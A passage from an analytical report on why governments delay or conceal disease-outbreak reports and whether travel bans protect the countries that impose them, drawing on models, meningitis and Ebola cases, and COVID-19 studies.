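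Ge's model also implies that this openness leaves isolated countries worse off. Before the change, they could hide an outbreak and avoid bans, but they received no offers of help. Afterwards, the threat of exposure leads them to report it even though reporting is no safer for them than before, and they face strong bans and receive limited help.

### Concealing an outbreak and not looking for one

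A government can also avoid learning about an outbreak by testing less. If outsiders later discover the outbreak, the government faces restrictions, but they can't expose a cover-up because it didn't know about the outbreak. In the first example, its expected loss is therefore G + qR, without P. The table compares this with the other two choices, leaving out the cost of surveillance.

| Chance that outsiders find out | Loss if it knows and reports | Expected loss if it knows and conceals | Expected loss if it never looks |
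|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 52 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 108 | 80 |

When q is between 0.5 and 0.7, the government would report an outbreak it knew about but would rather not know. Harsher penalties for concealment do not change this, because they never fall on a government that did not look for outbreaks. The payment of just over 28 isn't enough either. At q = 0.3, it cuts the loss from reporting to just under 52, but a government that never looks loses only 40. The payment would have to exceed 40 plus the cost of surveillance for the government to be better off looking.

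These figures overstate the benefit of not knowing about an outbreak, because they assume that a government that conceals one does nothing to contain it. In practice, it can isolate patients quietly. Malani and Laxminarayan make a similar assumption, and in their model a country that does not intend to report spends nothing on surveillance. A country with decent hospitals of its own would still spend something. The more realistic conclusion is that fear of restrictions reduces surveillance, especially where the government could do little about an outbreak without foreign help.

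*The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Resources, 2009), a plain-language account by the same two researchers, describes a separate model in which countries invest less in surveillance for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, because detecting them early brings less benefit. In that model, restrictions that grow with the size of the outbreak at the time of reporting can improve surveillance, because they reward early reporting.

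The IHR treat hiding a known outbreak differently from not knowing about one. The notification deadline starts when officials assess an event, so a ministry that does not test for a disease may never have anything to report. The IHR also require states to maintain surveillance, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a ministry could not afford the tests or chose not to run them.

### What the simple condition leaves out

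Governments deal with the same trading partners in one outbreak after another. If a country reports honestly this time, its partners may believe it the next time it reports nothing, and not impose preemptive restrictions. Malani and Laxminarayan acknowledge that their single-round game omits this effect. But the National Research Council's committee notes that reputation can also discourage reporting, because countries want others to see them as healthy places. A harsh response to one country's report also raises the R that every government expects from the next report.

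**Officials below the national government.** A report usually has to pass through a clinic, a district and a province before it reaches the national government, but the condition treats a country as a single decision-maker. If each of the three passes on 80 percent of the outbreaks it learns of, the national government hears of only about half. Each level also has its own R. A mayor's town may lose its whole tourist season, while the aid goes to a ministry elsewhere. In Central Java, people who kept a few chickens feared that reporting an outbreak would anger their neighbours, because officials would also cull birds within two to five kilometres.

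*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists from 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them. Twenty said that fear of economic damage had a high impact on reporting, and another 24 said it had some impact. The respondents were volunteers, so these shares may not hold for the profession as a whole. Such fears also affect local governments. One interviewee described a tourist municipality that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak.

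Officials may also conceal an outbreak to protect their careers, or because it would show that public services had failed. They can do this by giving the disease a vaguer name. According to the committee, officials in India reported cholera as gastroenteritis, and several Caribbean countries called dengue a "viral fever" to protect tourism. An official who reports an outbreak may lose their job, and aid to the country does not offset that loss.

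**Scientists who publish independently** can leave a government with little to decide. Once scientists in Botswana had uploaded the Omicron sequences to a public database, for example, q was close to 1. Aid organisations can have a similar effect, as Médecins Sans Frontières did when it shared information about Ebola in Guinea. But a government that cannot hide an outbreak from its scientists may try to silence them, or stop funding the work that would reveal the next outbreak.

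R includes flights and holidays that people cancel on their own out of fear, and Article 43 does not cover these cancellations. Hotels in China lost 80 percent of their guests during SARS, according to figures cited by Lencucha and Bandara. Kenya lost visitors during the West African Ebola epidemic although it was far from the outbreak. Because an outbreak can reduce travel to other countries too, a country's neighbours may also press it to play the outbreak down.

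Suppose public fear accounts for 60 of the 100 in the first example. If every government obeyed the law and imposed no restrictions, R would fall to 60. At q = 0.3, both sides of the condition would equal 42, so the government would still gain nothing by reporting. If fear accounted for more than 60, even a perfectly enforced ban on restrictions would not be enough.

### What would count as evidence?

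If the condition is roughly right, governments should report less often or more slowly when they expect heavier restrictions, and more often or faster when a report brings them something valuable. A new penalty should matter least in countries where nobody would take silence to mean there was no outbreak. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tested these predictions on African meningitis reports. Ge predicts that a higher chance of discovery should most affect countries that expect harsh bans and little help, and checks this against WHO's published outbreak reports.

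Fear of restrictions should also reduce testing. A study that counts only the days between detection and notification would miss this effect, because undetected outbreaks are not in its data. It could therefore find prompt reporting in a country that has stopped looking for outbreaks.

The main rival explanation is that poor countries report late because they lack staff and laboratories. In a survey by Talwar and colleagues, half of the epidemiologists said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, a larger share than for any other barrier. Slow reports from poor countries are therefore weak evidence that their governments fear restrictions. Better evidence would be a country that reported differently, with the same staff, when the restrictions or rewards it expected changed. If its reporting stayed the same after a large change, either the condition would be wrong about that country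 or the change would have been too small to alter its decision.

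## Do governments in fact delay reports because they fear restrictions?

Some governments probably do delay reports because they fear restrictions, but this is hard to prove. Researchers can usually find out when a government reported an outbreak, and sometimes when the outbreak began. They can rarely tell what officials knew in between or why those officials waited. The most informative studies therefore compare how governments reported before and after the consequences of reporting changed.

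### Meningitis reports and the pilgrimage to Mecca

African meningitis reports come closest to a test of whether governments delay reporting because they fear restrictions. Meningitis broke out during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, and from 1988 Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost US$55. Many travellers could not afford it. Saudi officials enforced the rule loosely but reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common. A government that reported an outbreak could therefore expect stricter enforcement against its pilgrims.

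After a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996, WHO set up an international group to supply subsidised meningitis vaccine. To get it, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. This gave countries an incentive to report cases despite the penalty the Saudi rule had attached to reporting.

Laxminarayan and colleagues compared the reports of 54 African countries before and after each change. They counted a country as reporting in a given year if it told WHO of any meningitis cases that year. The share of countries reporting showed almost no trend from 1980 to 1987. Relative to that period, the share fell by about 5 percentage points a year from 1989 to 1995, then rose by about 6 points a year from 1997 to 2002.

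The researchers used measles reports to check whether health ministries had become worse at reporting disease in general. Measured against measles, the fall in meningitis reporting shrinks to 3.4 points a year. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 0.7, so there may have been no fall. The evidence for the later rise is much stronger, at 6.6 points a year with a range of about 2.7 to 10.5.

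As the theory predicts, most of the fall occurred outside the "meningitis belt". The belt is a group of 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks, so other countries would have suspected outbreaks there even if governments had not reported them. The fall was also larger in countries where Muslims made up more than 1 percent of the population, but the comparison group seems to have contained only six countries, too few to support a firm conclusion.

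The fall may instead reflect an ordinary lull between epidemics. Meningitis epidemics in the region recur every 5 to 12 years, and the number of countries reporting cases peaked in 1987. In a lull, a country that usually has few cases can easily have none, while a country in the belt can lose most of its cases and still have some to report. The number of reporting countries would therefore have fallen mainly outside the belt. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that a real decline in outbreaks would have reduced reporting in the worst-affected countries too, but this argument is weak because they counted only whether a country reported any cases.

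Reporting may also have risen after 1996 because WHO introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis at about that time. The researchers reply that a better method should have increased reporting most inside the meningitis belt, whereas the rise was larger outside it. But countries in the belt were already more likely to report, so they had less room to improve.

The researchers caution that a study like this can't prove causation. The study is fairly good evidence that the offer of vaccine prompted countries to report, and weaker evidence that the Saudi rule deterred them. The rule was far milder than a flight ban, so a harsher penalty might have had a clearer effect. The study also measures whether a country reported at all during a year, so it cannot show whether fear delayed any report.

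### Unwilling or unable?

*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) uses a dataset on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It finds evidence that states report late because they are unwilling to report, and not only because they lack the capacity.

This finding is the most direct statistical support for the claim. But researchers can only roughly measure a country's capacity to report, and they have to infer its government's willingness from delays. If a study's measure of capacity misses something, such as bad roads between clinics and laboratories, the resulting delay can look like reluctance. Some uses of the finding also overstate it, since fear of restrictions could contribute to many late reports without being the main cause of most of them.

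Other research has the same difficulty. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013) compares WHO's reports with earlier ones on ProMED-mail, an email service for disease specialists. The time between the two was related to a country's civil liberties and level of human development. The researchers acknowledged they may have overstated the effect of transparency, because they had no data on communications infrastructure.

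*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (2014) links internet access and a free press to shorter delays. A free press makes an outbreak harder to hide, which could explain the link, but countries with widespread internet access also tend to have better hospitals, and journalists can alert a health ministry to an outbreak it did not know about.

### Did the threat of exposure bring in more reports?

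The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations let WHO publicize outbreaks without a government's agreement. Ge used this change to test whether the threat of exposure has the most effect on countries that expect harsh bans.

Ge counted the notices about 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*, which announces confirmed outbreaks of international importance. Nobody can directly observe what restrictions a government expects, so Ge used the difference between its votes and those of the United States in the UN General Assembly as a proxy. This measure has some support, since travel bans during the COVID-19 pandemic were stronger between countries that were further apart politically.

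After 2005, notices about countries that voted unlike the United States increased relative to notices about countries that voted like it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In the simplest calculation, one point of difference on the voting scale is associated with an increase of about 8 percent in one plus the yearly number of notices. When Ge allows for a separate curved time trend in each country, the increase is about 38 percent. In one of the other versions, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

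Ge still found an increase in notices for politically distant countries after removing notices that gave no sign of government cooperation. This suggests that the increase did not come only from WHO publishing outbreaks over governments' objections. Repeated updates did not explain it either, because these countries had fewer notices per outbreak after the reform. Countries that voted differently from China or Russia showed no similar increase.

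These checks make it more likely that the reform changed what governments did, but they don't show that governments had previously kept quiet because of travel bans. A government may also report an outbreak to avoid the embarrassment of having WHO announce it first, which would produce the same result. The starting date is also debatable. Ge counts the reform from 2005, two years before the revised IHR took effect, reasonably arguing that governments had already learned from SARS that WHO might act without them. But that makes it harder to separate the effect of the new legal power from the effect of everything else governments learned from SARS.

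### Official reports and the news

If fear of restrictions delays reports, the delays should be longest for the diseases that most alarm other countries. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) looked for this pattern using HealthMap, which collects outbreak news from the web. For 111 outbreaks from June to December 2012, it compared the first official report with the first unofficial one, often a news story.

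Official reports came a median of 1.26 days after unofficial ones. Unofficial sources were first 70 percent of the time, sometimes by very little. The BBC, for instance, reported seven cases of Legionnaires' disease in the English city of Stoke-on-Trent 31 minutes before the government's health agency. Earlier comparisons found typical delays of 4 to 16 days, but they used different diseases and sources, so the improvement may be only partly real.

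Outbreaks that officials reported first did not differ significantly in severity from the others, averaging 3.58 and 3.68 respectively on HealthMap's five-point scale. When the official report contained more information than the news, it came a median of 6.8 days later, which suggests that officials had spent the time confirming cases.

The findings of Bahk and colleagues count a little against the idea that governments routinely hold back reports of alarming outbreaks. However, they built their sample from official reports, so it could not include a government that never reported an outbreak. The official sources also included WHO and other international bodies, whose reports reveal little about the affected government. In 27 percent of the outbreaks, officials published the same information as the news, but 1 to 51 days later. Bahk and colleagues attribute this delay to bureaucracy and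 the need for confirmation, but an outside observer could not distinguish these causes from reluctance to report.

### Why is concealment hard to measure?

Researchers can study only the outbreaks that governments reported or that somebody else exposed, and these may differ from the ones that stayed hidden. Counts of late reports therefore probably miss the worst cases of concealment, though they also include many honest delays.

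It is also hard to establish when a government learned of an outbreak. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues measured the time from an outbreak's first symptoms to its discovery and to the first public communication about it, and found little improvement between 2010 and 2014. Concealment should lengthen the time between discovery and announcement, while poor laboratories should delay discovery. But the discovery date often comes from the ministry that may have hidden the outbreak, and officials who concealed it for two weeks can report discovering it two weeks later than they did.

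A government's motive may be unclear even when it is known to have concealed an outbreak. WHO's media-scanning network detected signs of an outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002, but the Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for more information. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003. The next day the health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths from what turned out to be SARS, and it later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November. Part of the delay was deliberate, but China's secrecy rules also contributed, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much the fear of lost trade mattered.

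Interviews can only partly answer this question, because few officials will volunteer that they hid an outbreak. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2024) notes that earlier research had mostly examined whether countries were able to detect and report outbreaks. In one such study, officials from Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda named problems with laboratories, transport and staffing, which are real but much easier to admit to than reluctance to report.

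### Do South Africa and Uganda disprove the theory?

Britain barred travellers from South Africa after the country reported the Beta variant, but South Africa still reported Omicron eleven months later. A government penalized for reporting one outbreak therefore does not always hide the next. The case is weaker evidence on whether penalties delay reports on average, because scientists in Botswana had already published Omicron sequences, and South Africa could have gained only a few days by staying silent.

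South Africa's decision also cannot show how the Omicron bans affected later reporting. WHO warned at the time that the bans could discourage countries from sharing data. This is still a reasonable prediction, but the statistical studies described above cannot test it because they all use data from before the bans. A proper test might compare how long laboratories took to upload virus sequences before and after November 2021, in countries that faced bans and countries that did not. It would also have to allow for the decline in testing and funding as the pandemic receded.

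The DRC and Uganda also reported Ebola in 2026, despite the restrictions West Africa had faced in 2014. *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (Think Global Health, 2026), an article by ten specialists, credits both countries with reporting quickly and argues that they should have been paid for it.

Uganda's report is weak evidence against the theory that governments delay reports because they fear restrictions. Uganda had little to gain from silence, because its first patient had travelled from the DRC, whose own outbreak was about to become public. The DRC is a more useful case because its outbreak had spread for weeks before anyone announced it.

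### Why did officials recognise the 2026 outbreak so late?

The virus had probably been spreading since February. In June, CDC researchers judged that it could plausibly have passed from an animal to a human in mid- or late February, according to *Congo-Brazzaville* (Bos, 2026). In August, WHO's regional director for Africa said that genetic analysis also pointed to February.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
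|---|---|
| Mid- to late February | Plausible time of the first human infection |
| 30 March | A series of deaths was causing fear around the town of Mongbwalu, according to a later Red Cross report |
| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker, had symptoms |
| 5 May | Congolese officials told WHO about an unknown illness with high mortality |
| 14 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus |
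| 15 May | The government declared the outbreak |

Nobody has established that Ebola caused the March deaths. There were other warnings in the region. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four clusters of similar illness in March and April, including 35 cases in Burundi near the Congolese border. The Burundi patients tested negative for the major viruses of the Ebola family, so that cluster may have been unrelated to the epidemic.

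Doctors had good reason to suspect another disease, because early Ebola looks like malaria or typhoid, which are both common in Ituri. Africa CDC still blamed a "critically low initial index of clinical suspicion" among local health workers, and WHO reached the same view in internal documents quoted in Dawn's *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected in Congo*.

The laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, then got false negatives because its test cartridges detected only the Zaire strain, which had caused most of the country's earlier outbreaks. In MyJoyOnline's *Congo* (2026), Jean-Jacques Muyembe, director of the national laboratory in Kinshasa, said that the Bunia laboratory set the negative samples aside when it should have sent them on. Only Kinshasa and Goma had the equipment to identify other strains, and rebels controlled Goma. When the samples finally reached Kinshasa,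 they were at 17°C instead of the required 4°C and were too small for many tests.

Muyembe has an obvious interest in blaming a provincial laboratory for the delay. Even so, wrong cartridges and badly packed samples are ordinary surveillance failures, and the government's later conduct doesn't look like concealment. Congolese officials alerted WHO before they knew the cause of the illness, and the government declared the outbreak a day after confirmation. Straight Arrow News' *How Congo's latest Ebola outbreak unfolded* (2026) notes that this was the country's 17th Ebola outbreak since 1976, so the government had a long record of handling the disease publicly.

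Whether cuts in American aid weakened surveillance is more disputed. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had staff across the DRC who gathered information about disease, until the US government closed the agency's mission there in 2025. A former official says in WXXI News' *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) that the agency had also helped to transport samples, and once used humanitarian funds to get a plane to move some from Ituri. The State Department told NPR that it was false to claim the changes had harmed its ability to respond to Ebola. That reply doesn't address detection, which the critics were also talking about.

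An earlier outbreak gives the critics some support. According to ISGlobal, a health research institute, the DRC confirmed an outbreak of the same virus in 2012 within days of detecting it, so the strain's rarity can't explain the whole delay. But a single earlier outbreak is weak evidence, and fighting in Ituri had intensified in the months before the 2026 declaration.

Aid for transport would also have made no difference while the samples sat in Bunia, but it could have saved some days in late April and May, after somebody decided to send them. Losing staff who might have heard about the deaths in March may have mattered more, though nobody knows whether they would have raised the alarm.

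Weak surveillance is therefore a much better explanation for the late recognition. A foreign government had paid for much of the surveillance, and its withdrawal of the money probably made the problem worse, by an unknown amount. It is hard to rule out that the DRC's government also preferred not to look, but it did not choose the cuts.

### How strong is the case?

Governments are known to sometimes withhold reports of outbreaks, and there is fairly good evidence that they respond to incentives. The best evidence concerns a reward, the meningitis vaccine. The evidence that penalties discourage reporting is weaker, because the fall in meningitis reports may have reflected a natural lull in the disease and the other studies rely on inferences about what governments feared.

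Fear of restrictions plausibly delays some reports, particularly where an outbreak is easy to hide and the government expects little help. Worsnop's and Ge's results both fit this, but neither can be used to estimate how many days a typical travel ban delays the next country's report.

Advocates of reform often go further. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, wrote that "states will not rapidly and transparently report outbreaks if economic harm is their reward", but in 2021 South Africa did report rapidly and transparently, despite the economic harm. The ten specialists in Think Global Health claim more cautiously that concealment becomes economically rational when reporting causes economic harm. Even this is true only if the government has a fair chance of keeping the outbreak secret and would not gain more from foreign help. The claim that fear of restrictions is the main cause of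 late reporting worldwide is still only an assertion, and the 2026 epidemic, the most destructive recent case of late recognition, does not support it.

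## Do travel bans protect the countries that impose them?

A government can defend a travel ban even if the ban will only delay a disease's arrival. Its first duty is to its own people, who will fall ill if it guesses wrong, and it has to decide before anyone knows how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. A needless ban is the less serious mistake, because the government can lift it after three weeks but can't undo an epidemic. Even a short delay gives hospitals time to train staff and laboratories time to prepare tests. If a vaccine is on the way, the delay also lets more people get vaccinated before the virus arrives.

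During COVID-19, the case for travel bans was strongest on islands. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) cites research on New Zealand, which restricted international travel, took strict measures at home and eliminated community transmission until the Delta variant arrived, by which time vaccines were available. In Fiji, most early cases were detected in travellers in quarantine. *Pre-departure PCR testing of travellers for SARS-CoV-2 was an effective tool* (2025) credits testing before departure with limiting the early spread in Greenland, where the authorities can control all traffic in and out. Some small Pacific islands seem to have kept out the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 by closing their borders completely.

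These places combined entry bans with other measures. New Zealand also had strict measures at home, so its border restrictions cannot be credited with the whole result, and Greenland's success came from testing. Not every island can copy them. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (2025) suggests that a long closure like Australia's would probably not have been feasible in Britain.

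### How much time does a ban buy?

Suppose an epidemic abroad doubles every three days and sends ten infected travellers a day to a country. Travel restrictions cut that number by 90 percent, to one a day. But the epidemic abroad keeps growing, so infected arrivals rise to two a day after three days, four after six, and about ten after ten, as many as before the restrictions. If the arrivals infect other people at the same pace as before, the country has the same epidemic about ten days later.

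In general:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / share of infected arrivals that remains)

If cases abroad double every three days, cutting travel by 50 percent delays the disease's arrival by about three days. A 90 percent cut delays it by about ten days, because cases need about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold and offset the cut. A 99 percent cut delays it by about 20 days. Each further tenfold reduction adds only ten days, so a country can avoid the disease altogether only by stopping every infected traveller or keeping the ban until the epidemic abroad is over.

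This calculation assumes that:

- the restrictions start before the disease is spreading in the country, and stay in force;
- the epidemic abroad keeps doubling at the same pace, and no other country becomes a source;
- the government does nothing else to slow the disease at home;
- enough infected people travel for luck to make little difference.

The third assumption understates the benefit of a ban for a government that uses its ten days well, for example to vaccinate people. The first overstates the benefit for most governments, because they usually act late. If 50 residents already have the disease when the ban begins, about 500 will have it within ten days even if nobody else arrives.

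Influenza simulations give similar results until restrictions become nearly total. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* (2020) reviews one in which an 80 percent restriction delays the export of cases by 5.3 days, a 90 percent restriction by 11.7 days, and a 99 percent restriction by 131.7 days. The last delay is far longer than the formula predicts, presumably because so few infected people travel that the epidemic abroad can peak before it reaches the next country. In a less encouraging model of the 2009 influenza pandemic, from *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, the delay grew only with the logarithm of the restriction and stayed under 20 days for every country.

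The same 2020 review found only one study of restrictions that used data from real epidemics. In that study, the peak in influenza deaths came two weeks late when international flights fell by 27 percent. The formula predicts a much shorter delay, less than half a doubling time, so something other than the drop in flights probably contributed.

How well travel restrictions work depends heavily on how complete they are and how early they start. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (2014) summarises a model of Hong Kong in which, for a moderately contagious strain, a 99 percent cut in air, land and sea travel delayed the epidemic's peak by about three months. Cutting air travel alone by 99 percent delayed it by two weeks at most. In another model in that review, restrictions that began more than six weeks after the first alert had no effect, however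 strict they were.

By the same formula, if the affected country reports ten days sooner, every other government gains as much time as it would from a 90 percent cut in arrivals, without stopping flights. A ban that led the next country to report ten days late would cancel its own benefit. Nobody has measured how often that happens, but ten days is not a long delay for a hesitant government.

### What the reviews of COVID-19 measures found

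*Can international travel-related control measures contain the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 62 studies found in searches up to November 2020. Of these, 49 were modelling studies, including all 31 that examined reducing or stopping cross-border travel. Most of those 31 predicted some benefit, but the predicted delay to an outbreak ranged from less than a day to 85 days.

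Cochrane rated this evidence as very low certainty, which means that the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimates. The evidence is therefore too weak to show either that a ban will work or that it cannot.

Later reviews have not made the evidence much stronger. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) reports that early restrictions may have cut imported cases by 26 to 90 percent and delayed outbreaks by up to 26 days. It says these figures are probably too high, because many of the studies ignored the lockdown of Wuhan, where the pandemic began. An assessment of 94 earlier reviews, cited in the 2025 British review, again found very low certainty in the evidence for travel measures. Bates and colleagues (2026) cite a typical delay of one to three weeks.

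The best real-world evidence for acting early comes from *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19* (Yang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022), which compared 165 countries from January to July 2020. Countries that had some travel control in place before their first reported case reached their first peak an average of 36 days later than the others (95 percent interval, 10 to 61 days). Their time to the peak was still about 22 percent longer after adjusting for population density and domestic measures.

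A 36-day delay would be valuable, but the comparison is biased. A remote country with few flights gets its first case late, so it has more time to introduce a control before then, and its epidemic would have peaked late anyway. "Any control" also included screening, so the result does not show the effect of bans alone. After adjustment, countries that had their strictest controls in place before their first case did not have a later peak in deaths, though there were only 20 of them.

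Genetic evidence is similarly mixed. *Phylogeography of 27,000 SARS-CoV-2 Genomes* traces how often the virus entered each region in early 2020. New introductions to East Asia seem to have stopped before the end of March, when most of its countries were imposing strict entry rules. But those countries also had strict lockdowns, as did much of Europe, the main source of infections at the time, so the effect of the entry rules is hard to isolate.

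### How far had Omicron spread before the bans?

Omicron was hard to stop with travel bans because it spread quickly and had left southern Africa before anyone identified it. In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) compared 115,622 Omicron genomes from around the world, including 48,748 from England. They built a family tree of the virus and used it to estimate when each English branch arrived from abroad.

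"Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1" identified at least 6,455 separate introductions of the variant to England. Some 70 percent led to no detectable onward spread. The eight largest branches accounted for more than 60 percent of the sampled English genomes, and six of those eight had arrived before Britain's restrictions began on 26 November 2021. Three may have arrived before 15 November, more than a week before South Africa reported the variant.

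Introductions up to 15 December, when Britain lifted its restrictions, led to about 80 percent of England's reported infections with this form of Omicron by the end of January. That share includes infections from introductions both before and during the ban. Only 29 of the 399 branches from that period arrived before the ban began on 26 November, but they included most of the largest ones because early arrivals had longer to spread.

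The first introductions came mostly from South Africa, but by early December many came from other countries with large outbreaks and busy air links to England. Introductions also appear to have risen in the few days between the first report and the ban, perhaps because people hurried to travel. Tsui and colleagues did not estimate how many infections the ban prevented, but their results suggest that it could have delayed the spread by a few days at best, because it did not stop most of the largest branches from growing.

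McLaughlin and colleagues call Canada's Omicron travel ban largely ineffective. Southern Africa was the source of about 3 percent of the branches of the main Omicron strain in Canada before the ban and about 1 percent during it. The United States, which the ban did not cover, was the source of 72 percent over the whole period.

Canada seems to have gained more from its flight bans against earlier variants. Within four weeks of its suspension of flights from India in April 2021, introductions of Delta from India fell to less than a seventh of their previous rate. India's share of Delta introductions fell from 95 percent to 25 percent. By late June more introductions were coming from the United States and Europe, but Canada had used those two months to vaccinate people.

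McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that all of Canada's measures against variants averted up to 995 introductions, 971,000 diagnosed cases and 561 deaths. They call these figures an upper bound, with good reason. For the 17-day ban on British flights, they estimate that 724 missing travellers would have brought 97 more introductions. That means more than one in eight would have carried the Alpha variant into Canada, a very high rate for ordinary passengers. They also estimate that the ban delayed the peak of the Alpha wave by 34 days, twice the length of the ban. This is hard to reconcile with simple exponential growth, because infections already in Canada kept multiplying during the ban.

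The comparison between variants is still informative, even if the totals are not. Canada's ban on travel from India worked better because nearly all of Canada's Delta infections were coming from that one country when the ban started. By contrast, *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* (2025) found that Delta entered Iraq through neighbouring countries as well as from southern Asia, and that targeted bans delayed neither Delta nor Omicron there.

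### Does the argument hold for Ebola?

The virus that causes COVID-19 spreads through the air, often from people who do not know they are ill, so one unnoticed traveller can start an epidemic. Ebola does not spread through the air, and people are generally not contagious before they have symptoms. A hospital that recognises an imported case can usually stop it from spreading further. A rich country is therefore very unlikely to have an Ebola epidemic, and if it bars travellers, it is trying to avoid a few dangerous cases rather than delay an epidemic.

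Bogoch and colleagues used flight schedules, earlier passenger itineraries and case numbers to model how many infected people would fly out of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in late 2014. They projected 2.8 a month, and *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* reports the same figure. The projection accounted for flight restrictions, which had cut seats by 51 to 85 percent, depending on the country. If infected passengers rise in proportion to seats, roughly 6 to 19 would have flown out each month on normal schedules. Cancelled flights may therefore have stopped some infected people from leaving the three countries.

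Few airline passengers are known to have flown abroad while infected with Ebola. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* lists two who left the area around Liberia's capital between May and late September 2014, one flying to Lagos and one to Dallas.

In *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, Otsuki and Nishiura (2016) estimated that the restrictions reduced each country's chance of importing a case between mid-July and mid-September 2014 by about 20 percent in relative terms, but by less than one percentage point in absolute terms. A fall from 3 percent to 2.4 percent, for example, would fit both figures.

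The data were limited because only six countries imported a case in those two months, and four of them had deliberately flown in patients for treatment. The model also relied on the assumption that governments and airlines had closed 75 percent of the relevant routes. But even if the restrictions had a larger effect, most countries would have gained little because their risk was already so low.

African countries gained a longer delay, about 30 days in an earlier simulation that Otsuki and Nishiura cite. This is plausible because Ebola cases were doubling only every 15 to 30 days, and a 75 percent cut in travel delays the disease's arrival by two doubling times. An extra month could be very useful to a country with weak hospitals, where an imported case might well start an outbreak. About 64 percent of air passengers from the three affected countries were bound for low-income and lower-middle-income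 countries. These countries therefore had a stronger case for an Ebola ban than the United States or Canada. However, the disease spread between West African countries mainly across land borders, which are much harder to close than airports.

*Ebola disease outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), an assessment by the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), reached a similar conclusion for Europe in the first week of the 2026 emergency. It did not recommend travel restrictions, and judged that they had been of limited public health value in earlier Ebola outbreaks. The epidemic has since grown far beyond the roughly 600 suspected cases known then, so more infected people are likely to travel than the agency expected. But this does not change how Ebola spreads or how easily a European hospital could contain it.

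### Testing and quarantine instead of a ban

An entry ban usually exempts citizens, who may be just as likely to carry the disease, whereas quarantine can apply to everyone. If half of all infected arrivals are returning citizens, a ban that stops every foreigner only halves infected arrivals, which delays the outbreak by the time cases take to double.

*Mathematical modeling of public health policy for international travelers (PHPIT)* (2025) estimates how much each measure would have reduced the number of COVID-19 cases that Thailand missed at its border. The last column of the table applies the delay formula to those estimates.

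| Measure | Reduction in missed cases | Delay if cases double every three days |
|---|---|---|
| One test just before departure | 14% | Less than a day |
| One test on arrival | 29% | 1.5 days |
| 7-day quarantine | 80% | 7 days |
| 10-day quarantine | 88% | 9 days |
| 14-day quarantine | 94% | 12 days |

On these figures, a ten-day quarantine gives a country almost as much time as a 90 percent cut in arrivals, and people can still travel. This matters for Article 43, where the test is whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough. But the estimates come from a model, and quarantine works only if people comply and the country has enough rooms and staff.

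The estimates for tests may be too low. In the real-life studies that Cochrane reviewed, tests found between 58 and 90 percent of infected travellers, and quarantine combined with screening found between 68 and 92 percent. Screening for symptoms found less than 54 percent in nearly all the studies.

For Ebola, Bogoch and colleagues favoured checking travellers on departure. Officials at three airports could have assessed every air passenger from the affected countries, whereas checks on arrival would have needed staff in many more places. A passenger still incubating the disease passes either check. *Effectiveness of traveller screening for emerging pathogens is shaped by epidemiology* (2015) found that airport screening misses many infected people in every scenario it modelled. ECDC therefore wants officials to ask returning travellers what they were exposed to, and to have those at risk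 monitor their own health.

### What do bans cost the outbreak response?

Restrictions can also make an outbreak harder to stop at its source, which would leave the restricting countries at greater risk. The evidence for this is mostly testimony. In *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020), the epidemiologist David Heymann says that COVID-19 restrictions significantly affected deliveries of protective equipment and ventilators and hampered the movement of humanitarian workers and technical experts. He gives no figures, and in early 2020 every country was trying to buy the same equipment, which would have caused shortages even with open borders.

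The cut in airline seats in 2014 is solid evidence that West Africa became harder to reach during the Ebola outbreak. ECDC also accepts that restrictions there can harm response operations and supply chains. It is much less clear how many health workers arrived late, or how many infections resulted.

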